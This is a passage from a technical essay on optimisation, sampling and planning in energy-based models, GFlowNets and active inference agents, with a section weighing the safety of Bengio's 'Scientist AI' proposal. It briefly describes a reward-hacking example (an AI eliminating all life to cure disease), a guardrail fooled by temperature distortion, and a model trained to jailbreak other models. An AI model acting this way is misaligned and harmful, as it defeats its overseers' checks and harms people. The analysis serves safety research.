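A problem can have the overlap gap and still be easy for some methods. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) shows that finding the shortest path between two points in a random network has the property, although ordinary route-finding algorithms solve it quickly. Removing one link can change the shortest route completely. An exact route-finder switches to the new route at once, which a stable algorithm can't do. The kitchen robot could therefore escape its trap on the wrong side of the table by running a route-finder on a map instead of taking more descent steps. Keeping the best of many restarts is also unstable, because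 a small change to the problem can change which run is best, so the overlap-gap argument does not directly cover it.

### Landscapes made by training

A defender of the smooth-conversion claim can fairly object that none of these energies came from a trained network. An adversary designed the pit, and random clubs have no pattern for a network to learn. Random problems also vary in difficulty. Gamarnik reports that for a generalisation of 3-SAT with K variables in each clause, the Survey Propagation method is highly effective when K is small, but when K is large it fails well before there are so many clauses that no solution exists.

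Training can also make a landscape easier to descend. Du and colleagues run descent during training and penalise the network when the result is far from the right answer, which favours energies on which descent reaches that answer. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a smooth landscape, although the ones they plotted looked consistent. A designer can get a guarantee by restricting the network. Karimi and colleagues mention PLNets, which are networks built to satisfy the PL condition in their inputs. If the candidate is the input and μ/C is not too small, the smooth-conversion claim holds for such a network by construction.

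On hard problems, an energy with this guarantee may have the wrong minima. Suppose a designer had a fast procedure that turned any solvable 3-SAT problem into an energy that is quick to compute, satisfies the PL condition with a reasonable μ/C, and has its global minima exactly at the solutions. Descent would then find a solution quickly, which contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An energy that is quick to compute and easy to descend must therefore have its minima in the wrong places for some problems. On those problems, training has closed the search gap by opening a model gap, and the agent confidently returns a wrong answer where it would otherwise have got stuck.

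The theory doesn't determine how often this happens on the tasks agents face, or what the budget curve of a particular trained energy looks like. Researchers can measure both experimentally if they know the global minimum independently, for example by using puzzles small enough to solve exactly. Otherwise they can't tell a finished search from one still crossing a plateau. They also need to record the true cost at each budget, because on a landscape smoothed by training, a wrong answer may have the lowest energy.

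## Sampling from an energy and minimising it

Adding random noise to each step of descent lets a candidate climb out of a valley, but it also keeps the search from settling. The search spends more time at low energies than at high ones, and the candidate it holds when it stops is a sample from a probability distribution. How closely this sampling resembles global optimisation depends on the temperature parameter and on whether the search runs long enough to reach that distribution.

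### The Boltzmann distribution

The Boltzmann distribution gives a candidate y the probability

p(y) = exp(−E(y)/T) / Z

where T is the temperature and Z is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all candidates, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one candidate's energy is lower than another's by T, it is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely. At a high temperature all candidates are almost equally likely, and at a low one small differences in energy matter a great deal.

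In the zero-temperature limit, all the probability moves to the global minima. To prove this, suppose that m candidates tie for the lowest energy E*, and that the other M candidates all have energies at least Δ higher. Dividing every weight by exp(−E*/T) leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each global minimum now has weight 1 and each other candidate has weight at most exp(−Δ/T), so the probability of drawing anything other than a global minimum is at most

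(M/m) exp(−Δ/T).

This goes to zero as T does, and the global minima share the remaining probability equally. For candidates that vary continuously within a bounded region, we can compare those with energies more than δ above the minimum to those less than δ/2 above it. The first group's probability divided by the second's is at most the ratio of their volumes times exp(−δ/2T), which also goes to zero, however small δ is.

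A sampler at zero temperature would therefore be the ideal global optimiser. In the double valley, a fairly low temperature comes close. At T = 0.1, the energy difference of 0.60 makes the bottom of the deeper valley about 400 times as likely as the bottom of the shallower one. The deeper valley is slightly narrower, so the valley as a whole is about 360 times as likely as the other. At T = 0.05, this ratio for the whole valleys rises to about 144,000.

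### Descent with noise

Langevin dynamics is the usual way to turn descent into sampling:

y(t+1) = y(t) − a ∇E(y(t)) + √(2aT) ξ(t)

Here ξ(t) is a fresh random number for each coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With T = 0 this becomes the descent rule. Dai and Du explain that the samples follow the Boltzmann distribution only as the step size shrinks to zero, and that any practical step size introduces an error. A system can remove the error by testing each proposed step and sometimes rejecting it. The test uses only energy differences, so the system never needs to compute Z, which would mean summing over every candidate.

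The run must also be long enough for the candidate to cross the barriers between valleys. The time this takes grows in proportion to exp(h/T), where h is the height of the climb. Leaving the shallower side of the double valley means climbing 0.72, which multiplies the waiting time by e^7.2, or about 1,300, at T = 0.1 and by e^14.3, or about 1.7 million, at T = 0.05. With a step size of 0.01, Hendrik Kramers's 1940 formula gives an average wait of about 155,000 steps at T = 0.1 and 200 million at T = 0.05. Cooling therefore brings the distribution closer to the ideal global optimiser's choice, but the sampler takes much longer to reach that distribution.

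Restarts take far less computation here, since each one finds the better valley about half the time within a few hundred steps. With the fifty valleys, Langevin dynamics takes far less. Each coordinate receives its own noise and crosses its own barrier independently of the others, so coordinates that are already correct mostly stay correct. At T = 0.1, Langevin dynamics typically gets all fifty right within about 600,000 steps, and after that they are all right about 87% of the time. Random restarts needed about 5 × 10¹⁴ runs, because each restart discards the coordinates that were already correct.

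Noise therefore helps most when a bad plan can be repaired piece by piece over low barriers. If a better plan requires many changes at once, each of which makes the plan worse on its own, the barrier grows with the number of changes and the waiting time grows exponentially. Dai and Du also describe Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the candidate momentum so it travels further between random changes of direction. It still crosses a barrier only when a random draw gives it enough speed.

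### Cooling slowly enough

Simulated annealing is meant to combine the benefits of high and low temperatures. It starts hot, when barriers are easy to cross, and cools gradually so that the candidate settles in a deep valley. In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman proved, in a paper on restoring damaged images, that the method finds a global minimum if the temperature at step k stays above c/log k for a large enough constant c. In 1988 Bruce Hajek worked out exactly how large c must be for a search over a finite set of candidates. Each local minimum that isn't global requires some climb to reach a lower point, and c must be at least the largest of these climbs.

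A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. At temperature T, the chance that a step begins a successful climb of height h is about exp(−h/T). If T = c/log k at step k, this equals k^(−h/c). When c is at least h, these chances add up to infinity over an endless run, so the candidate is certain to escape eventually. When c is smaller, the sum is finite and the candidate may stay trapped forever.

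For the double valley, c must be at least 0.72. The schedule then takes about 1,300 steps to cool to 0.1, about 1.7 million to cool to 0.05, and about 10³¹ to cool to 0.01, which would take more than 400 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Practitioners cool much faster, as the Gemans did in their own experiments, and so lose the guarantee.

### A million mediocre options

A sampler can also miss the best option, even with unlimited time, because there are so many others. Suppose one option has energy 0 and a million options have energy 5. At T = 1, the best option is about 148 times as likely as any one of the others, but together the others have nearly all the probability.

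| Temperature | Probability of the best option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 0.362 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% |

N options with the same energy E have a combined weight of N exp(−E/T), the same as a single option with energy E − T log N. Physicists call this a free energy. At T = 1 the million options have a free energy of 5 − 13.8 = −8.8, well below the best option's 0. The two are equal at T = 5/13.8, or about 0.36, and most of the shift in probability between them happens within a narrow range around that temperature.

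Whether this makes a sampler safer depends on which options are harmful. If the million other options are careless plans that tend to break glasses, a low temperature is safer. If the option at 0 is there only because the network wrongly gave it a low energy, a sampler at T = 1 picks it 0.015% of the time, while the ideal global optimiser always picks it.

### Temperature as the price of information

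The same formula appears in a theory of decisions by agents with limited resources. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed in 2013 that such an agent starts with a default distribution p₀ over its actions and pays for every departure from it. If q is the distribution it ends up using, it minimises

average energy under q + T × KL(q ‖ p₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The temperature is then a price: how much energy the agent must save to justify one unit of information about which action to take. The best q is proportional to p₀(y) exp(−E(y)/T), because any other choice costs more by exactly T times its divergence from this one, and a divergence is never negative.

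In the example above, singling out one option among a million costs log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 units of information, and saves 5 units of energy. This is worth paying for if the price is below 5/13.8, which is again about 0.36. When information is free, the agent picks a global minimum, and when it is very expensive, the agent sticks to its default. (Precision in active inference plays a similar role, as an inverse temperature.)

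The temperature in this theory represents a penalty on information, not on computation. Making computers cheaper therefore doesn't necessarily lower the temperature and gradually turn a bounded agent into an ideal global optimiser, as the theory suggests. Identifying the best of the 2⁵⁰ minima in the fifty valleys takes 50 bits of information by any method, but the computation needed varies enormously with what the searcher knows. The formula describes what a limited agent should choose at a given temperature, and a separate argument has to show that a particular machine can make that choice.

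### GFlowNets

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, do the expensive part of sampling during training. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, such as a molecule from fragments or a text from words, and it learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a reward R. Designers often raise the reward to a power b to control how strongly the network favours the best objects. Since

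R^b = exp(b log R),

this is a Boltzmann distribution with energy E = −log R and temperature 1/b.

The name comes from picturing probability as water. It enters at the empty object, splits at every choice, and should arrive at each finished object in an amount equal to its reward. For text, where only one sequence of steps leads to each result, a common training loss is

(log Z + log π(y) − b log R(y))²

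where π(y) is the probability that the network produces y, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward. If the loss is zero for every y, then π(y) = R(y)^b / Z, exactly as intended.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a close relative of GFlowNets, rewards an agent for keeping its choices random as well as for scoring well. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) shows that the two methods are "two faces of the same coin" once the reward is corrected for the number of orders in which an object can be built. Without this correction, an object that can be built in a thousand orders is sampled a thousand times too often, so here too the number of ways to build an object can outweigh its reward.

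At run time a trained GFlowNet crosses no barriers, so it avoids the long waits of Langevin dynamics. But training has to find the good objects, and that search can get stuck too. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) gives a simple example in which the network moves along a chain of 100 states and can stop at any of them. Stopping at either end gives a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere else gives 1. The network should stop at the far end about a third of the time. When it learned only from its own attempts, training failed to converge in a reasonable time. If an untrained network stops with probability one half at each state, it reaches the far end about once in 2⁹⁹ attempts.

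A network can have a low loss on every object it has produced and still miss one it has never produced. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) finds that a low loss is good evidence of accurate sampling only if the training examples cover the places where the network is wrong. *Particle GFlowNets* (2026) calls these networks "notoriously difficult to train".

### Is proportional sampling safer than maximising?

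A GFlowNet spreads its choices over many good options, while a maximiser commits to one, but this difference alone does not show that the GFlowNet is safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), which contains the best-known safety proposal that draws on GFlowNets, traces much of the danger from advanced AI to training that maximises reward. In one of its examples, an AI told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases achieves a perfect score by eliminating all life. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that generates explanations of the world and calculates probabilities from them, and suggests that its inference could build on GFlowNets. The claimed benefit is that the system should avoid overconfidence, because it keeps every plausible explanation in proportion to its probability.

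Sampling plans in proportion to their reward does not make a faulty reward function safe. Suppose an agent has 1,000 acceptable plans with reward 1 and one harmful plan that the reward function wrongly scores at 1,000. The agent will choose the harmful plan half the time.

| Power b | Probability of the harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 99.9% |
| Maximiser | 100% |

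Lowering b helps, but it also makes the agent less likely to choose good plans over useless ones, and at b = 0 the agent ignores the reward. No positive b is safe against every error. If the faulty score were a million, the harmful plan would have a 50% chance even at b = 0.5. Small probabilities also add up over repeated decisions. At 3.1% per decision, the chance of choosing the harmful plan at least once in 100 decisions is about 96%. Limiting the reward would help, and so would limiting how far any plan's probability can rise above its default, which is the idea behind quantilizers.

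Bengio's proposal avoids this problem by changing what the system samples. Its latest statement, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a network that estimates the probability that statements are true, given a fixed body of data. The correct target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and the system's prior assumptions. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Separate code chooses any actions, and a guardrail withholds an output if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

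For such a system, only b = 1 leaves the probabilities undistorted. If two explanations have probabilities of 60% and 40%, raising b to 10 turns them into 98% and 2%. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1% predicted chance of serious harm would block an action with a true risk of 5% at b = 1. At b = 2, the predicted risk falls to about 0.3%, so the guardrail would allow the action.

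Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare among those the training could produce and nothing in the training favours them. They leave out misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The earlier paper also acknowledges that a real network will only approximate the global optimum of its training objective, and the chain of 100 states shows how large an omission can be when a network is trained on its own samples. So the safety case depends mainly on the target and how the network learns it, and very little on the system's use of sampling.

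### Matching rewards in language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models that solve problems in maths and programming. The usual training methods, such as PPO and GRPO, reinforce answers that earn a high reward. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, argue that these methods make a model repeat its dominant style of solution. They train the model towards

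π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(βr(y))

where π_ref is the model before this training, r is the reward for answer y, and β, set to 15, is an inverse temperature. On six maths benchmarks, a model with 32 billion parameters rose from an average of 22.7% to 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, though PPO did better on two of the six. A language model that graded the variety of the solutions gave FlowRL nearly twice the score of the best alternative.

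FlowRL is much closer to maximising reward than its description suggests. It rescales rewards within each group of answers, so if half the answers are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. With β = 15, the target favours a right answer over a wrong one by an extra factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³. FlowRL also divides the log-probabilities by the answer's length. When the loss is zero, this multiplies the effective β by the number of tokens (words or parts of words), which makes the target even sharper. The remaining variety is among answers with the same reward.

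GRPO's objective includes a penalty for moving away from π_ref. Dai and Du show that with a penalty of weight λ, the ideal result is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ), which has the same form as FlowRL's target with β = 1/λ. "Maximising" and "matching" therefore differ in temperature, leaving aside how each method rescales rewards and limits its updates. FlowRL also minimises a divergence that, according to Dai and Du, tends to make an imperfect fit miss some of the target's peaks.

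FlowRL may not reach its target in practice. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, replaced FlowRL's learned estimate of log Z with random numbers and found that average accuracy did not fall (36.2% with random numbers, 35.6% with the learned estimate). This is not very surprising, because subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average update unchanged when the model learns from its own newly generated answers. Stronger evidence comes from a test on an artificial target with three separate peaks, where both versions produced nearly uniform samples after 500 steps and missed the peaks.

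Liu and colleagues instead estimate log Z from each batch of answers, because a learned estimate was unstable. *GFlowPO* (2026), which uses a GFlowNet to write prompts for language models, avoids a learned estimate for the same reason. Liu and colleagues' version reached 40.9% on the same benchmarks and scored 3.9 out of 5 for variety, compared with 2.6 for FlowRL and 1.2 for GRPO. Varying β from 1 to 15 changed accuracy by less than two percentage points in short training runs. A fifteenfold change in temperature should alter the target greatly, so either the reward already separated right from wrong answers at β = 1, or the runs ended long before the model reached the target.

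These results support the claim that the methods produce more varied solutions, at least as a language model judges them, but they don't show that the resulting models are safer. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used proportional sampling, which had also worked for maths, to train a model that was rewarded for getting other models to break their safety rules. On average, the model outperformed earlier attack methods.

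### When the most probable answer is odd

Image generation shows what happens as a sampler moves towards minimisation. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained an energy function for images and generated pictures by noisy descent from random noise. Training used 40 steps. By the paper's measures, using 60 steps made the pictures more recognisable and brought the whole collection closer to real photographs in quality and variety. With more steps, the pictures became still more recognisable, but the collection resembled real photographs less because the samples concentrated on the most typical images of each class.

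Taking larger steps had a similar effect. The sampler adds noise of a fixed size σ, and in the Langevin rule σ² = 2aT, where a is the step size and T is the temperature. Tripling the step size, as Lee and colleagues did, therefore cuts the temperature to a third. They present this as a useful way to control the output, since a user can take longer, larger steps for sharp images and shorter, smaller ones for variety.

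If a system could reach the global minimum, the result might not be typical at all. Suppose we toss a biased coin 1,000 times, with a 60% chance of heads each time. The most probable sequence is all heads, which is more than 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ sequences have exactly 600 heads, so in practice we see sequences like those and never the all-heads one. If the energy is minus the logarithm of the probability, sampling at T = 1 typically gives a sequence with roughly 600 heads, while minimising the energy gives 1,000 heads.

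Trained networks behave the same way. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2025), Rafał Karczewski, Markus Heinonen and Vikas Garg steered image generators towards images with unusually high probability under the models. These were often cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, which ordinary sampling doesn't produce. Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found a more extreme case in machine translation in 2019. Their exact search returned the translation with the highest probability under the model, and for more than half of the sentences in a standard English–German test set, that translation was empty. The usual approximate search missed the global optimum in most cases, even when it kept 100 partial translations at a time, so it usually returned German text rather than an empty translation.

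An energy that measures cost should therefore be treated differently from one that measures improbability. A lower cost is better, as long as the cost is accurate. An energy learned from examples of human behaviour measures how improbable a plan is for a person, but a planner that minimised it perfectly could still return a plan that no person would ever make.

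## Choosing among listed policies in active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed to describe living things. Engineers have since used it to build artificial agents. These agents minimise two quantities called free energies. In the standard version, for worlds with a finite number of states and actions, the agent uses descent only to work out what state the world is in. To choose an action, it scores every policy on a list and gives each one a Boltzmann probability.

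A policy here is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, such as "left, left, forward". The agent scores every policy on the list, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum among them. It can still miss a good plan if the plan isn't on the list or if every listed policy is too short to reach the payoff.

### Descending to a belief

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, simulate a rat in a maze. Either the left or the right arm contains a reward, and the other gives a shock. A cue in a third arm correctly indicates the reward's location 95% of the time. The rat can't see where the reward is, so it has to infer this hidden state from what it observes.

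The variational free energy of a belief q about the hidden state s, given an observation o, is

F(q) = KL(q ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o)

The first term is the divergence between the belief and the correct Bayesian answer. The second, called surprise, is large when the observation was improbable, and it doesn't depend on q. F is therefore lowest when the belief is correct. An agent usually can't compute the correct answer directly, but it can compute F from its own model by using an equivalent formula:

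F(q) = KL(q ‖ p(s)) − average of log p(o | s) under q

Suppose the rat thinks left and right equally likely, and then the cue points left. If it keeps its 50% belief in left, F is 1.52. If it raises that belief to 95%, F falls to its minimum of 0.69. F has no other minimum, so descent finds the right answer.

Larger problems require simplifications. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that treats the states at different moments as independent of each other under each policy. This reduces the computation, but it can create local minima of F that are not the global minimum. Suppose an object almost never moves, and the correct probabilities are 60% that it was in the left cupboard at two successive moments, 38% that it was in the right one both times, and 1% for a move in each direction. If the agent has to treat the two moments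 as independent, F has two local minima. In one, the agent is about 98% sure of the left cupboard at each moment, and in the other it is about 97% sure of the right. If descent starts with the agent 60% sure of the right cupboard at each moment, it ends at the second minimum, although the correct probability for the right cupboard is only 39%.

The agent then scores its policies using this false belief, and checking every policy doesn't correct it. So the standard scheme does have local minima, but they are in its beliefs.

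### Scoring a policy

Variational free energy concerns observations the agent already has. Expected free energy, written G, scores a policy by what it is likely to lead to:

G(π) = KL(predicted states ‖ preferred states) + ambiguity

where π is the policy. The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted states are from the agent's preferences. The agent represents its preferences as a probability distribution, in which better states have higher probabilities. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe if it knew the state. It is high in a dark room, where many observations are possible whatever the room contains, and switching on the light lowers it.

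If the preferences concern observations instead of hidden states, one can rearrange the score into two other parts, which credit the agent for reaching preferred observations and for the information it expects to gain about hidden states. Some versions also credit novelty, meaning information about how the world works, such as which squares of a maze give shocks.

Risk measures how far a policy's predicted outcomes differ from the preferred distribution, so a policy can score worse for avoiding a bad outcome completely. Suppose a robot's preferences give 95% probability to intact glasses and 5% to broken ones. A policy that breaks them 20% of the time has a risk of 0.14, one that never breaks them has a risk of 0.05, and one that breaks them 5% of the time has a risk of zero. If ambiguity is equal, the robot favours the policy that breaks them 5% of the time.

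### Precision

The agent turns scores into probabilities with

q(π) ∝ exp(−γ G(π))

where γ is the precision, which acts as an inverse temperature. With three policies on the list, the probabilities are:

| Expected free energy | Precision 1 | Precision 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 57% | 98% |
| 2.5 | 35% | 2% |
| 4.0 | 8% | about 0% |

Precision never changes the order of the policies. As precision approaches infinity (the zero-temperature limit), the agent becomes an ideal global optimiser over its list. Models of the brain associate precision with dopamine, and in some of them the agent raises its own precision when the scores differ widely. Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs*, note that non-biological applications usually set precision to 1.

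The agent carries out only the first action of a policy and then plans again. In the standard scheme, it adds up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the highest total. Several mediocre policies can therefore together outweigh the best one. Suppose one policy that starts by going left scores 2.0, and three that start by going right score 2.5 each, where lower is better. Going right has 65% of the probability at precision 1, but going left has 95% at precision 8.

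### The cost of looking ahead

An agent with four actions to choose from at each step has 1,024 possible policies five steps long, about a million ten steps long and about a trillion twenty steps long. Scoring them all soon takes too long, so designers of the standard scheme either keep the horizon short or choose a small set of permitted policies in advance. The agent cannot select a policy missing from this set, however good its score would have been.

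A short horizon can trap an agent even when it checks every policy. Friston and colleagues put their rat in a maze of 8 by 8 squares, some of which gave mild shocks. The rat preferred to be near the centre, knew where the shocks were, and could stay put or move one square at each step. With a horizon of up to three steps, it stopped close to the centre, behind a barrier of shock squares, because every short excursion scored worse than staying. With a horizon of four, it took the shortest route, which was eight moves long.

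At a horizon of one, this agent does local descent on a grid, comparing its own square with the neighbouring squares and moving to the best. A longer horizon lets it look past a wider barrier, but it can still get stuck at the next one. In the runs where it got trapped, the agent always found the best policy available at its horizon, so a better search of the same list would not have helped.

The improvement also came suddenly, which makes this another case in which results don't improve smoothly as the search budget grows. With five actions, there are 5 sequences at a horizon of one, 125 at three and 625 at four. The rat was still stuck at 125 sequences but reached its goal at 625.

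### Searching part of the tree

All the possible policies form a tree that branches at each action. Several methods look far ahead by exploring only part of this tree, and they differ in which parts they leave out.

The simplest way to prune policies is an Occam window. The agent adds up a policy's score step by step, stops when the running total is much higher than the best score it has found, and gives that policy a probability near zero. Risk and ambiguity are never negative, so a running total made only of these can't fall. If the agent compares this total with the full score of a completed policy, it will never discard the best policy. This guarantee no longer holds when novelty lowers the score, because the agent might later learn a great deal from a policy with a high early score. The window is also not enough for long horizons, as *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* acknowledges,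 because too many policies remain.

Friston and colleagues' paper describes sophisticated inference, in which later actions depend on what the agent observes. For each possible action, the agent predicts the likely observations, works out how each would change its beliefs, and uses those updated beliefs to score the next action. In the maze with the cue, if the reward is worth 2 and the shock −2, any sequence of actions fixed in advance has an average payoff of zero, because it commits the rat to an arm before the rat sees the cue. The plan "look at the cue, then go where it points" has an average payoff of 1.8.

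Friston and colleagues keep the tree manageable by no longer following a branch when the predicted probability of an action or an outcome falls below 1/16, or 6.25%. If an action has a 5% chance of leading to a state from which harm follows several steps later, the search therefore misses that harm. It can also miss a good plan. With two actions and a precision of 1, an action that scores more than about 2.7 worse than the other has a probability below 1/16. If the agent judges that action by its immediate score, it drops the action before finding out whether it leads to better results later.

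Maisto and colleagues instead grow the tree one branch at a time. Their agent repeatedly follows promising branches down from the present, adds a new one, scores it by expected free energy and passes the result back up. A bonus for rarely visited branches keeps it exploring. They tested this on a problem designed to mislead planners. At each level the agent can stop and take a reward. These rewards shrink with depth, but the agent gets the highest reward if it continues to the end. With 5,000 simulations, UCT, a widely used tree-search method, was already misled by the early rewards in a tree 10 levels deep. The active inference planner reached the end of trees with 10, 100 and 1,000 levels, though its performance declined with depth.

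It did worse on RockSample, a standard test in which a rover must find out which rocks are valuable and collect samples. The table gives average rewards, including some that Maisto and colleagues took from earlier work on two tree-search planners, DESPOT and POMCP.

| Planner | 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference tree search | 18.55 | 15.84 |
| POMCP | 16.80 | 18.64 |
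| DESPOT | 20.93 | 21.75 |

Maisto and colleagues call their results comparable with the state of the art, and point out that their planner also tries to reduce uncertainty, which the test doesn't reward. But on the larger grid, it scored 27% below DESPOT. It also relied on hand-written advice about which actions to try first. Without this advice, its scores fell to 13.43 and 6.15, but those runs also used much shallower trees to save memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much the advice contributed. Depth clearly mattered, because in the runs with advice, the planner still worked with trees about seven levels deep but failed with trees about three levels deep.

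The tree in this method branches on actions but not on observations. This keeps the tree small, but it leaves out plans such as "look, then go where the cue points", in which the second action depends on what the agent sees. Looking gains an advantage only from the credit the method gives for information.

*Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) makes the search tree part of the agent's model of the world and adds branches to the model as the search reaches them. Memory use depends on the number of extensions, not on the number of possible policies. With four actions and a horizon of ten, the standard scheme stores about ten million predicted beliefs, while a search with 1,000 extensions stores about a thousand. The agent has no predictions for branches it never adds. It uses the same rule as UCT to choose where to extend the tree, so misleading early rewards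 may be a problem here too. Champion and colleagues point out that programs play Go well while exploring very few positions, but those programs use trained networks to choose which positions to explore.

None of these methods can list every policy when actions vary continuously, as a robot arm's commands do. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) surveys agents that use deep learning in such settings, for example by training a network to propose actions directly. In 2025 Bert de Vries and colleagues showed that planning can also be written as minimising a variational free energy, if the agent's model includes extra terms for preferences and information. An agent that used descent for this would search for plans the same way it searches for beliefs, so it could get stuck on a plan that is only locally best, as the agent with the two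 cupboards did with its beliefs.

### When active inference maximises reward

Active inference can look like an alternative to maximising reward. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when the two agree. They give each state s a reward R(s) and set the agent's preferences to

C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s))

where a larger β means sharper preferences. Putting this into the expected free energy gives

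G(π) = −β × expected reward − entropy of predicted states + ambiguity + a constant

Entropy here measures how uncertain the predicted states are. As β grows without limit, the reward term outweighs all the others, so every policy that minimises expected free energy in this limit also maximises expected reward. Among policies tied for the highest reward, the agent chooses those with the most uncertain predicted states and the clearest observations. The proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and how its actions change the world, and that it infers hidden states exactly.

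Sharpening preferences is different from raising precision. Suppose a robot can take a familiar route with a certain reward of 1.0, or an unfamiliar one with equal chances of 1.0 and 0.8. The unfamiliar route has a lower average reward, 0.9, but its entropy is 0.69. If the robot can see which result it gets, this is also the amount of information it expects to gain. The probability that it chooses the familiar route is:

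| Sharpness of preferences (β) | Precision 1 | Precision 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 58% | 96% |
| 100 | 99.99% | about 100% |

In the first row, higher precision makes the robot choose the route with the lower reward almost every time. Precision multiplies the whole score, including the information term, so raising it makes the agent choose the best-scoring route more often without changing which route that is. Only a larger β gives reward more weight relative to information. Describing such an agent as "close to the zero-temperature limit" is therefore ambiguous unless the description specifies which of the two temperatures is low.

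Da Costa and colleagues also ask whether the agent acts optimally over several steps. They use Bellman optimality, which requires the agent to choose, in every state, the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose optimally later. They prove that, in the limit of sharp preferences, the standard scheme is Bellman optimal when it plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further. Sophisticated inference is Bellman optimal for any finite horizon.

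For example, a robot can go through door A or door B. Door A leads to one of two rooms, with equal probability. The robot gets a reward of 1 for turning left in one room or right in the other, and nothing for a wrong turn. Behind door B, it gets 0.6 whichever way it turns. The sequences "A, left" and "A, right" each have an average reward of 0.5, so the standard scheme picks B. But a robot that goes through A and sees which room it is in before choosing a turn gets 1 every time. Sophisticated inference finds this plan by working backwards from the second choice.

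The example depends on outcomes being partly random. In a fully predictable world, an agent loses nothing by fixing its actions in advance, and with sharp enough preferences the standard scheme chooses optimally at any horizon.

Da Costa and colleagues expect sophisticated inference to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most reward tasks, which is more than their theorems prove. They acknowledge that the published version generally doesn't infer states exactly, so its results depend on how good its approximations are. In Friston and colleagues' first experiment with the cue, the rat that planned two steps ahead kept checking the cue until trial 16 of 32, although the reward had been on the left since the first few trials. The rat that planned one step ahead stopped checking at trial 10. When visiting the cue carried a small penalty, the two-step rat stopped checking at trial 12, and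 the one-step rat never left the starting point.

Active inference agents can be unsafe whether or not they maximise reward. They do maximise it when their preferences are sharp and their horizon is long enough. With softer preferences, they accept some outcomes that nobody wants, as with the robot that prefers to break glasses 5% of the time. They also look for information that no task requires. When Friston and colleagues removed the rat's preferences about location and its knowledge of the shocks, it explored nearly all 64 squares of the maze in 64 moves. Without credit for gaining information, the same rat went back to its starting square after one move and stayed there.

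The standard scheme has a safety advantage because its policies are listed in advance. If a designer writes out twenty permitted policies, an engineer can read them all and delete any that look dangerous, and the agent can't plan anything else, whatever its precision. Methods that search deeper lack this advantage because they build their plans while the agent is running.

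## Energy-based reasoning models: what more inference compute buys

Researchers build energy-based reasoning models by training a network so that descending its energy leads to the right answer. They mostly test these models on puzzles with known solutions, such as Sudoku, where it is easy to measure how much extra search improves the answers.

Extra inference compute can go into more descent steps on one candidate or into restarts, which produce several candidates to compare by energy. Dai and Du describe both as ways of minimising the same energy, but the two methods fail for different reasons. More steps don't help a candidate that is stuck in a bad minimum, and more candidates help only if the right answer has a lower energy than the wrong ones.

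### Training through the descent steps

The most direct way to train such a model is to treat the descent steps as part of the network. For a puzzle x with the correct answer y*, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a random starting candidate y(0).
2. Take N descent steps, y(t+1) = y(t) − a ∇E(y(t), x).
3. Compute a loss that measures how far the result is from the correct answer, such as ‖y(N) − y*‖².
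4. Work backwards through the N steps to find how a small change in each weight of the network would change the loss, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The last step is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. It takes more compute here than usual because each descent step already contains a gradient, so backpropagation has to take the gradient of a gradient. Gladstone and colleagues use a shortcut that requires compute only in proportion to the size of the network. At run time the model performs only the first two steps.

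The training loss depends on where the candidate is after N steps, which may not be a minimum of the energy. Suppose the correct answer is the number 1, and the energy is a bowl whose lowest point, b, can move during training. Descent starts at 0, and each step covers half the remaining distance to b. Two steps cover three-quarters of the distance, so training with two steps gives zero loss when b is 1.33. The trained model then answers 1 after two steps. Further steps lower the energy but make the answer worse, moving it to 1.17 after three steps and 1.33 after ten.

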